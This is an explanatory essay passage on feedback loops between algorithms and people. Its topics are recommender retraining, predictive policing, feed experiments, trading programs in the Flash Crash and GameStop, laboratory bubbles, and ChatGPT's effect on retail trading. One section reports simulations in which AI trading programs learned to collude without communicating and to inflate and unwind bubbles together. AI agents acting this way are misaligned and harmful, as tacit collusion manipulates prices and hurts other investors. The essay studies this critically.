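In the simulation, people using MultiVAE discovered the same places. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and venues in the original data, but 57 per cent of the simulated links to newly discovered venues. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first includes places people already visited regularly and the second covers only places new to them. Mauro and colleagues describe their work as a what-if analysis, not as evidence of what recommenders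 have done to real cities.

They also tried retraining every day instead of every week and found no substantial difference. A comparison with no retraining would be more informative, because it would separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the original recommender. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used phone location records to simulate about three years of eating out by 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, with limits on how far people would travel and how many customers each venue could serve. They retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits in one version, and trained it only once, at the start, in the other.

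With retraining, between 21 and 71 per cent of venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the city and the recommender, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. In every city, retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of the loss. In Boston, the number of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks without retraining but kept growing for three years with it.

This happens because a venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the recommender no longer suggests it. In the main simulations everyone always follows the recommender, so nobody visits the venue by chance and returns it to the data. At lower adoption rates, some people would still go where they went in real life, so full adoption is probably close to the worst case. A venue with no visits in the simulation might also have plenty of real customers, because the simulation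 included only a sample of each city's residents.

Retraining increased segregation with one venue recommender and reduced it with two others. Weng and colleagues measured segregation by how evenly the time people spent in venues exposed them to different income groups. The first recommender sent people back to the places they visited most, which left them 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than in real life. Retraining accounted for about three quarters of this increase. The other two recommenders relied more on other people's visits and reduced segregation even before retraining, but one of them also left the most venues unvisited in every city.

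The recommender that produced the most segregation also best predicted people's real visits, because people tend to return to familiar places. A company choosing by accuracy on past data would therefore have picked that recommender in all four cities.

### Police patrols

A recommender's training data include choices that people made without its recommendations. Predictive policing systems, which use past crime records to decide where to send officers, can have less of this independent data, because patrols find crime only in the places they visit.

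Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and a patrol in either has a one in ten chance of finding a crime. For historical reasons, the police send 90 patrols to the first area and 10 to the second, and record nine crimes in the first and one in the second. If they then divide the next 100 patrols in proportion to recorded crime, they send 90 and 10 again. The allocation is performatively stable, since it produces records that lead the police to choose it again. Any other split, including an even one, would also be stable.

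*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and a black ball for one in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

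Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. After the first discovery in A, there are two red balls and one black, so the chance of returning to A is two thirds. A second discovery there raises it to three quarters. If the crime rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Starting with more balls makes extreme results less likely, but the police still never learn that the crime rates are equal.

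If crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, the model eventually sends all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove this for rates of 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B. Their goal is to match patrols to crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent of patrols.

How quickly patrols shift towards B depends on how long the police keep old records. Suppose they split 1,000 patrols evenly between A and B at first, then allocate them each year in proportion to the previous year's recorded crimes alone. They find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so the next year B gets 1.1 times as many patrols as A. That year B has 1.21 times as many recorded crimes, and the ratio keeps growing by a tenth each year. B has about two thirds of the patrols after seven years and more than 90 per cent after 24.

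In the urn, old records count as much as new ones, so the change is far slower. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, B's share reaches two thirds only when there are 10,240 red balls and 20,480 black ones. This takes nearly 290,000 patrols, or about 790 years at one a day. The proof of where the process ends therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a real police force would get anywhere near that point.

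Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every round. They based it on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the simulation converged on sending every patrol there.

Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reports reflect the true rates and count as much as patrol records, B's share settles at 53.6 per cent under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. The correct share is 52.4 per cent, so reports remove nearly all of the error in this case, though Ensign and colleagues emphasise that they don't remove it entirely. This result assumes that residents in both areas are equally willing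 to call the police.

Their correction discards patrol records in proportion to how heavily the police patrol each area. In the first example, 90 per cent of patrols went to the first area, so the police discard 90 per cent of its nine records and keep 0.9 on average. They have a 10 per cent chance of discarding the second area's single record, so they also keep 0.9 on average. The corrected records show equal crime, so the allocation moves towards an even split. This wastes most of the data, but the police could get the same result by keeping every record and dividing each area's count by its share of patrols.

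The correction adjusts the data, so the police can apply it without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system used by the Los Angeles police. The allocation varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated noisily around the correct share when it was applied.

The correction removes the bias caused by where patrols go, but not bias in what officers record there. If officers record twice as many offences per patrol in one area for the same amount of crime, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrol records and residents' reports both track true crime, and warn that the correction may fail if they don't. Their model also has only two areas and ignores the possibility that patrols deter crime.

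### What feed experiments measure

Researchers who run experiments on social media do not have to invent rules for how people behave. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and became more conservative on some political questions. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation and immigration. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

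*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a likely reason for the asymmetry. Users on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching back to the chronological feed. That feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm still influenced what these users saw after it was turned off.

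Complex-systems researchers call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares it to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram have the same problem. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that showing users fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not reduce polarisation. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the earlier experiments could not show whether the algorithm had shaped people's views beforehand.

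Even without this problem, an experiment that changes the feed for some users mainly measures how the feed affects people. It usually misses how people's changed behaviour then alters the feed. Suppose a new ranking changes each user's behaviour by one unit, and each retraining passes 90 per cent of the average change back to everyone. If all users get the new ranking, the total effect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If 1 per cent of users get it, the average change is only 0.01, so retraining passes back very little, and it affects treated and untreated users equally. The difference between the groups is therefore still 1, a tenth of the effect of a full rollout.

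With negative feedback, the experiment would exaggerate the effect. If each retraining reverses 80 per cent of the average change, a full rollout has a total effect of about 0.56, but the experiment still shows 1. These examples assume that one model learns from everybody's data. When the system learns separately from each user, an experiment that lasts long enough to include retraining can capture more of the loop.

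People also affect each other directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook users could tell others that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the first group would have missed more than four fifths of the effect. In other experiments, the effect can spread from treated users to the comparison group, which makes it look smaller.

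*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Jonathan Stray and colleagues, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, summarises the result as a modest reduction in polarisation without a substantial loss of engagement. This is good evidence that a different ranking can affect the people who see it. But even a trial this large doesn't show what would happen if everyone saw the new ranking, because people who write posts would then have reason to change what they write, and the platforms would retrain their models on the new behaviour.

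Simulations can include the whole loop, but their results depend on the rules researchers write for how simulated people behave. Weng and colleagues note that simulations have found that recommenders increase individual diversity and reduce collective diversity, while a randomised experiment on Spotify found the opposite.

Experimenters can test a whole loop with real people if they create several copies of it. In the MusicLab experiment of 2006, which Lerman describes, participants rated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by previous downloads. Songs that got an early lead became more visible and attracted more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and its quality, measured without the ranking, was a poor guide to its success. Each version had its own ranking and audience, so the experiment captured how each influenced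 the other. However, the ranking followed a fixed rule. Comparable tests of a recommender that learns would need many separate populations and enough time to retrain it in each.

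## How trading algorithms respond to human herding

On the MusicLab site, each download changed a ranking that later visitors saw. In a financial market, the price plays a similar role. When people herd into a share, trading programs respond to the rising price and the rush of orders, and their trades push the price either further up or back down.

### Orders, liquidity and price impact

Someone buying a share can place a limit order, setting the most she will pay and waiting for a seller, or a market order, buying immediately at the best available price. The exchange lists the waiting limit orders in an order book. Traders call the stream of incoming orders the order flow and watch whether buyers or sellers dominate it.

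Suppose the lowest offers in the book are 300 shares at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 300 at $10.03. A market order for 100 shares leaves the best price at $10.01. An order for 700 uses up the two cheapest offers and part of the third, so the best price rises to $10.03. This rise is the order's price impact. A market is liquid when so many orders are waiting near the current price that even a large trade has little impact.

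Market makers supply many of the waiting orders. They offer to buy at, say, $9.99 and sell at $10.01, and they earn the difference. If everyone else is selling, they end up holding shares that are losing value, so they limit how many they hold. Many market makers are now programs. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues write in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* that automated systems carry out most transactions in financial markets.

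The loop gain of a herd depends on both liquidity and how strongly people react to the price. Suppose every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by one cent, and nervous investors sell another 800 shares for each cent it falls. The gain is 0.8, so a single sale of 1,000 shares eventually lowers the price by five cents. Programs can change this result in several ways:

| What the programs do | Loop gain | Effect of one sale of 1,000 shares |
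|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | price falls 5 cents in all |
| Buy 300 shares for each cent the price falls | 0.5 | price falls 2 cents in all |
| Sell 300 shares for each cent the price falls | 1.1 | fall keeps growing |
| Cancel half of the waiting orders | 1.6 | fall keeps growing, and faster |

### Following, opposing and anticipating the crowd

Trading programs that follow momentum amplify a herd, while those that trade against the trend dampen it. *When Finance Meets Physics*, a 2014 paper on high-speed trading, classifies market making as negative feedback because market makers buy when others want to sell and vice versa.

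But this damping has a limit. Once market makers, the traders who act as go-betweens, reach the limit of what they will hold, they stop absorbing the herd's sales and may have to sell as well. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares, over four days ending on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, and on 6 May a single investor set out to sell 75,000.

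Other programs try to anticipate orders. Kirilenko and colleagues divided the go-betweens into Market Makers and High Frequency Traders, with the latter accounting for much more of the trading. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell, while High Frequency Traders tended to buy as it rose. On the three ordinary days, if High Frequency Traders were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. One explanation is that a fast program detects a signal and buys at a slower trader's old price before that trader can update it. This makes prices move sooner, but not necessarily further. It amplifies a herd if people respond to the quicker rise by buying more.

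Programs can also amplify a herd without trading, by withdrawing their waiting orders when prices become volatile. If half of the waiting orders disappear, each sale moves the price twice as far. In the example, the feedback loop then runs away instead of settling, even though investors are no more nervous than before. A market maker may have good reason to withdraw, since doing so spares it losses that it could not have prevented alone.

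Bao and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Feldman and Friedman in which people traded alongside programs that kept adjusting their holdings towards higher expected payoffs. People tended to destabilise markets of five people and five programs, but had no clear effect in markets of 30 traders, of whom at least 25 were programs. The larger markets also had a smaller share of people, so it's unclear whether the difference came from market size, the share of people, or both.

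### Reading the crowd's mood

A program can also estimate sentiment from what people write about a share. It amplifies herding if it trades with that sentiment and dampens herding if it trades against it. Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), in *Wisdom or Whims*, studied more than 77 million messages posted from 2012 to 2022 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They used GPT-4 to label 20,000 messages and trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest.

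About 28 per cent of the messages that mentioned a strategy used technical analysis, the attempt to predict prices from patterns in past prices. When these messages were optimistic about a share, its later returns tended to be lower. Later returns tended to be higher when the optimism was based on a company's earnings or value. Optimistic technical messages also tended to coincide with herding on Robinhood, a commission-free trading app. Chen and colleagues identified this herding from sharp increases in the number of people holding a share.

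They then compared the messages with an existing AI signal that also uses technical patterns. A portfolio that bought the shares the signal favoured and bet against those it disfavoured earned an abnormal return of 10.2 per cent a year. The return was 13.4 per cent when the signal disagreed with the technical messages, but the strategy made no profit when the two agreed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the strategy makes most of its money by exploiting retail investors' misuse of technical signals. A program that buys what the crowd is wrongly selling should push the price back towards a sensible level, so the strategy looks like negative feedback. But the study calculated returns for a signal and didn't observe trades by AI firms, so it can't show how much those trades moved prices. The signal and the investors' messages could also be opposite reactions to the same price patterns. In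 that case, the strategy might have earned the same return if nobody had posted anything.

### When it pays to feed the herd

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) argued in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that informed traders may do better by buying early and encouraging trend-chasers to follow than by selling what a herd has made too expensive, which would help correct the price.

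Arnold and Brunner restate the model in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, and the invented numbers here illustrate their version. An asset is worth $100 on average until good news raises its value to $110. Speculators learn the news at date 1 and ordinary investors at date 2, when trading ends. Trend-chasers ignore the news, and at date 2 they buy half a share for every dollar the price rose at date 1. For every dollar the price exceeds the asset's value, the other investors together are willing to be one share short, meaning they owe a share that they have sold but don't own.

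Without speculators, the price stays at $100 at date 1 and rises to $110 at date 2. Trading then ends before the trend-chasers can react.

If the price rose by $10 to $110 at date 1 in a market with speculators, trend-chasers would buy five shares at date 2 and push the price to $115. Speculators foresee this and pay more at date 1, but the bigger rise attracts more trend-chasing, and each extra dollar on the date 1 price adds 50 cents to the date 2 price. Both prices settle at $120. The trend-chasers buy ten shares from the informed investors at that price, although the shares are worth $110 on average. The speculators' profit compensates them for the risk that the final payoff turns out higher than expected.

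In this model, competition among the speculators pushes the price too high because each of them correctly expects the trend-chasers to arrive. This can happen without anyone deceiving or coordinating with anyone else.

Arnold and Brunner show that this result depends heavily on timing. If trading continues for one more date, the trend-chasers have stopped reacting to the first price jump by the final date, so nobody can sell them overpriced shares then. With the same numbers, speculators take the price straight to $110 and keep it there. Without speculators, the price would reach $110 later and then overshoot to $115, so here they dampen the herd. Arnold and Brunner conclude that rational speculation most likely stabilises prices, and that any overreaction tends to be small. This weakens the claim that speculators usually feed the herd, but not the claim that they can profit from doing so.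 Whether they feed or dampen it depends on how long trend-chasers keep reacting, which speculators know exactly in both models but can only estimate in a real market.

### AI speculators that plan ahead

Dou (2026) presented a newer version of the argument, developed with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The model again has trend-chasers, along with arbitrageurs who want to correct mispricing but face constraints. The informed speculators are now few and large, so each one's profit depends on what the others do.

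These speculators can profit by buying aggressively together, waiting for the trend-chasers to push the price higher, and then selling together. They can also do the reverse and create a "negative bubble", in which the price falls too low. Dou identifies two obstacles. Once a bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to defect, for example by selling before the others. And if someone defects so early that no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing the defector.

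The researchers tested whether AI programs would overcome these obstacles without instructions to cooperate. The programs used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, describes the basic version, Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest expected payoff but sometimes tries another, and after each step it blends the new result into the old estimate.

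In the group's earlier work, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), programs learned to collude without communicating. The newer programs have planning modules that account for how an action now will change later conditions. A purchase that looks too expensive by itself can then be worthwhile because it raises the price and attracts trend-chasers.

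The planning programs learned to create bubbles together and then unwind their positions, without communication or shared intent. They coordinated through rules that depend on the price, so each program could respond to the others through price changes. The programs amplified the herd most when its trend-chasing was already strong, converging on strategies that destabilised prices.

This evidence comes only from simulations. Goldstein says data limitations make this hard to study in real markets, and argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to the outside world more easily than experiments on people. That is plausible for the speculators, because a firm could deploy the same kind of program. It is less convincing for the trend-chasers, because the researchers built them into the simulation. Real investors who kept losing money this way might give up or be replaced by new ones with the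 same habit, and the danger depends on which happens. Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

### The Flash Crash

The events of 6 May 2010 provide much better evidence about how real programs behave under pressure, although the programs involved were mostly simple trading rules, not learning systems. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the day.

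Markets were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting orders to buy E-mini contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

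This volume rule created a feedback loop. If the program sold 1,000 contracts in a minute and nobody resold them, they would add 1,000 to that minute's volume, and the program would sell another 90 in the next minute. But if traders resold them until each had changed hands 12 times within the minute, they would add 12,000 to the volume, and the program would sell another 1,080. These numbers are invented, but the regulators did find that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

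The crash in the E-mini then took only a few minutes:

- High-frequency traders bought many of the early contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The price fell by about 3 per cent.
- In 14 seconds from 2.45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. The regulators call this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7 per cent, and the orders waiting to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.
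- At 2.45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange used an auction to set a new starting price. The price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and kept running until about 2.51. It made more than half of its sales after the worst of the crash, while prices were rising, so its selling alone can't account for the fall. After the pause, other people and programs became willing to buy again.

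Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between related assets, had meanwhile bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold shares, which supported the futures price but pushed share prices down. Many firms' trading systems then stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Some shares had so few buyers that they traded at a cent, while others traded at $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the market price when they don't want to trade. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

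People made several of the important decisions. The company chose the program and its settings, and the program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The trading firms had decided in advance when their systems should stop. After the systems stopped, staff had to decide whether to resume, and many reduced their trading or withdrew. Some suspected faulty data, while others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A few firms switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

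Kirilenko and colleagues found that the High Frequency Traders' holdings responded to prices in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, whereas the Market Makers' response changed. This suggests that the fast programs did not malfunction, since the same behaviour can be harmless in a liquid market and harmful in one with few buyers. In a 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. *Rock around the Clock*, a 2014 simulation study, suggests a larger role for these traders. Its simulated market had flash crashes only when they were present, but the researchers had written that market's rules.

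Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. The regulators treat the large sale as the trigger. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the order flow hours earlier, which suggests that the market was already fragile. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises Cespa and Foucault's theory that the crash came from a feedback loop, in which lower liquidity makes prices less informative and less informative prices reduce liquidity further. Accounts of the sale itself also differ. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders. Some of these explanations are compatible, because a large sale can trigger a crash in a market that is already fragile.

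### GameStop

In January 2021, small investors rushed to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, and the price soared. Popular accounts attributed the rise to two feedback loops.

One was a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. When the price rises, they may have to buy the shares back to limit their losses, which raises the price further. The other was a gamma squeeze, which involves call options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A market maker who sells a call usually buys some shares as a hedge, in case the owner uses that right. As the share price rises, the market maker has to buy more shares to stay hedged, which pushes the price up again. Hedging follows a formula, so a program can do it without estimating what GameStop is worth.

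The SEC's *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021) tested both explanations. It found that short sellers' purchases probably contributed to the rise but were a small fraction of all buying, and that the price stayed high after those purchases ended. It concluded that positive sentiment sustained the increase over several weeks. It found no evidence of a gamma squeeze. The growth in options trading came mostly from puts, which give the right to sell, and market makers were buying calls, not selling them.

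*An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) disputes both findings. The SEC staff's trading data began on 24 December 2020, so anyone who had sold short earlier that month would appear to have no position. The staff also examined only accounts with larger short positions, which could leave out many purchases by smaller short sellers.

The academics point out that puts can also lead market makers to buy shares. A market maker who sells a put hedges by selling shares short and has to buy some back as the price rises, so heavy buying of puts is not evidence against a squeeze. The staff's finding about calls is stronger evidence against one, because a market maker who owns calls hedges by selling more shares as the price rises, which dampens the increase. The total effect depends on all the positions. The academics estimate that hedging accounted for a large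 volume of trading, but acknowledge that they can't determine the size of either squeeze without the regulator's confidential data.

The mechanisms in the popular story can therefore work, but the evidence doesn't show that they drove most of the rise. The story may still have influenced the price if belief in a squeeze attracted buyers, even if short sellers bought relatively little. The SEC staff say they can't determine why people bought, but that some may have wanted to keep a short squeeze going.

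## How human traders respond to algorithms and AI advice

Traders' expectations about algorithms can move prices even if no algorithm places an order. This is hard to test in a real market, where nobody knows exactly what a share is worth or why people traded it. Economists therefore run small laboratory markets, in which they set the asset's value and control what participants know.

### Why bubbles form in the laboratory

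Most of these experiments build on a design that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2015) used a close copy. Six people each start with four units of an asset and 720 units of experimental money, and trade by computer for 15 one-minute rounds. After each round, every unit pays its owner a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60, with equal probability. The average dividend is 24, so a unit is worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and loses 24 in value each round, until it is worth nothing after the last dividend. Participants have a printed table of these values.

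If everyone were rational and indifferent to risk, and knew that the others were too, nobody would pay more than the value in the table. But Smith's group found that prices started below that value, rose far above it and crashed towards the end. The price was often higher than the most that the remaining dividends could pay in total. In round 10, for example, six dividends remain, so a unit is worth 144 on average and can pay at most 360.

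One explanation is that people doubt each other's judgement. A trader who knows that a unit is worth 144 may still pay 200 for it, and so help to inflate the bubble, if she expects to sell it for 220 a minute later. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite an experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan that supports this explanation. All the participants answered questions about how the market worked, but the researchers told only some groups that everyone else had answered them too. Those groups traded less and had smaller bubbles. Excitement also seems to matter, since other researchers produced larger bubbles by showing people exciting videos before trading began.

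### Expecting an algorithm

Farjam and Kirchkamp tested whether people trade differently when they merely expect an algorithm to take part. They first asked 12 people how they thought an algorithm would trade in this market and turned the answers into a word cloud. They showed the cloud to all later participants and said that they had programmed the algorithm to match it. They told one group that only people would trade, and another that an algorithm might take part. Each of these groups had 72 men trading in 12 markets, with no algorithm. A third group did trade with an algorithm, so the announcement to the second group was true.

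Prices stayed closer to the asset's value when participants thought an algorithm might be present. The difference between the groups was probably 15 to 44 per cent of the average mispricing. Trading speed and the size of price jumps between trades did not clearly differ.

The researchers could only speculate about the cause. People may have been less excited about trading against a machine than against a person, or they may have expected the machine to be more rational. In the second case, a buyer would be less confident of reselling an overpriced unit, so the expectation alone would reduce the loop gain, even if the algorithm did nothing.

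But two other experiments did not find this benefit. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, studied how people trade when algorithms might be present. The possible algorithms either made markets or engaged in spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Only people actually traded, as the version published in 2024 under the same title makes clear. When algorithms might be present, people's first price forecasts were further from the asset's value and more volatile, and people waited longer before placing an order. This caution is understandable, because someone who suspects spoofing has good reason to distrust the order book.

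*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) describes the other experiment, a side test by Martin Angerer, Tibor Neugebauer and Jason Shachat. Participants read that an algorithm might take part, but no algorithm did, and prices were no more accurate than without the announcement.

These results may differ because people had different algorithms in mind. Farjam and Kirchkamp's word cloud gave all participants a similar picture of the algorithm, drawn from the expectations of people like them, whereas a possible spoofer is a threat. This explanation is untested, and the experiments differed in other ways. A better test would use one market design and vary only the description of the algorithm. It would also need new participants, because people's expectations of trading programs may have changed since Farjam and Kirchkamp ran their sessions in 2014.

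### When the algorithms really trade

The main experiment in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023) added programs that traded. Nine people traded two assets, A and B, for ten periods, and B's dividend was always 24 higher than A's. With five dividends left, B should cost 120 more than A. If one person offers to sell A for 130 while another bids 260 for B, a program can buy A and sell B. It receives 130 from the two trades and gives up 120 in dividends, for a certain profit of 10.

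All the programs brought the difference between the two prices closer to the correct amount, but only one type, which posted its own waiting orders, also brought prices closer to what the assets were worth. The difference can be correct even during a bubble. For example, with five dividends left, A is worth 120 and B is worth 240. If they trade at 220 and 340, both are overpriced by 100, but the difference is still 120, so a program that responds only to errors in the difference has nothing to correct.

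The design of the algorithm can also make bubbles worse. Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, told participants that none, four or seven of the eight traders in their market were programs. Some of the programs imitated inexperienced human traders. With more programs, people reacted less emotionally, but bubbles were larger. This suggests that calmer traders aren't enough to prevent a bubble. However, the programs' own orders may have enlarged the bubbles, so the result doesn't show that people traded less sensibly. The study was also small, with 72 people and only three sessions without programs.

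The researchers controlled the programs in these experiments. Asparouhova and colleagues instead let participants run their own in 13 sessions in Melbourne, and compared these sessions with four of manual trading. Participants chose whether a robot should buy, sell or do both, and at what price. A "maker" robot kept an order waiting in the order book, while a "taker" placed no order until someone else offered its price. Participants could also trade by hand while their robots ran.

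The researchers expected the robots to reduce bubbles because setting one up requires a person to think ahead, and the asset's known value is the obvious price to choose. They expected the strongest effect when people couldn't stop a robot once they had started it, because mistakes would then be more costly. They also ran a version with a penalty for not using a robot.

Adding robots made no statistically significant difference to the size of the bubbles. In manual sessions, the average trade was $1.79 away from the asset's value, which started at $7.50. In the three versions with robots, the average was between $1.61 and $2.09.

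Trading was less orderly at first when people could use robots. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider than in manual trading until about the tenth of the 15 periods, and the first period had many sudden price jumps, both up and down. In one session, participants launched 35 robots in the first period but had only five running at any moment, because they kept stopping and replacing them. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the jumps to people trying and failing to coordinate on a price. They add that jumps were significantly more common than in manual trading only when people faced a penalty for not using a robot, so the availability of robots alone may not be the cause.

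The robots followed prices that people had chosen, which helps to explain why they didn't remove the bubbles. If a participant expects an asset worth $4 to sell for $7 and sets a robot to buy it at $6, the robot will overpay. Other participants also know that people like themselves set the robots, so they have less reason to expect rational trading than someone who thinks they are trading against an independent algorithm.

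Crashes were less likely in trades that involved a manual order, and people who used robots alongside manual trading earned more. Takers made up about 40 per cent of all robots, and participants launched more of them after periods with more mispricing. In a real market, researchers can't see a taker until it trades, so Asparouhova and colleagues warn that many could become active at once in a crisis, even if past records contain no sign of them.

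### When ChatGPT goes down

Many investors now use AI for advice while still placing their own orders. Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that over 40 per cent of retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) used generative AI to inform their investment decisions. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI would become the main source of retail investment advice by 2027 and reach 78 per cent of users by 2028. These figures are now fairly old, and they don't measure how closely people follow the advice. A person could count as a user whether they asked what a dividend is or which shares to sell.

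*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026), a working paper that cites these figures, uses outages to measure ChatGPT's effect on trading. ChatGPT had 21 full outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting 101 minutes on average. For each five-minute interval of an outage, the study compares trading in each of 2,340 US stocks with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. It identifies retail trades by the small price improvements that brokers typically give on retail orders.

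The results during outages were:

| Measure | Change when ChatGPT was unavailable |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | down 5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | down 6.3% |
| Price impact of trades | down 15% |
| Volatility specific to one firm | down 12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | down 20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | down 27.5% |

Unusual trading volumes suggest that investors also disagreed more about individual shares. Share prices moved together less. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1 per cent of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8 per cent at other times.

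Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer". On this view, investors who consult the same model make similar mistakes in response to it. These shared mistakes don't cancel out the way independent ones largely do.

Suppose 10,000 investors each misjudge a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 10 cents, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if a shared source of advice accounts for 5 per cent of the variance of each error, the average is typically wrong by about $2.24, and adding more investors who use the same source barely reduces this error.

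The same reasoning applies across shares. An investor can reduce the risk of errors about single companies by owning shares in many. But if a model makes its users too pessimistic about the whole market, that error affects every share in the portfolio. Diversification can't remove this risk, which economists call systematic, so the larger fall in market-level volatility matters to the argument.

Evidence also suggests that advice weakens negative feedback. Retail investors usually trade slightly against overnight price movements, which helps to absorb other people's orders. They did this much more during ChatGPT outages, so ChatGPT may normally draw their attention to the same signals and make them less likely to trade against the crowd.

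The main strength of this design is that investors didn't choose when ChatGPT would fail. OpenAI's reports gave causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none was obviously connected to the stock market. The fall in retail trading also remained after the study excluded company news and major economic announcements.

But there are several reasons for caution:

- The study has over 1.5 million observations but only 21 outages. Movements of the whole market affect every share at once, so a few unusually calm days could have a large influence on the result for market-level volatility.
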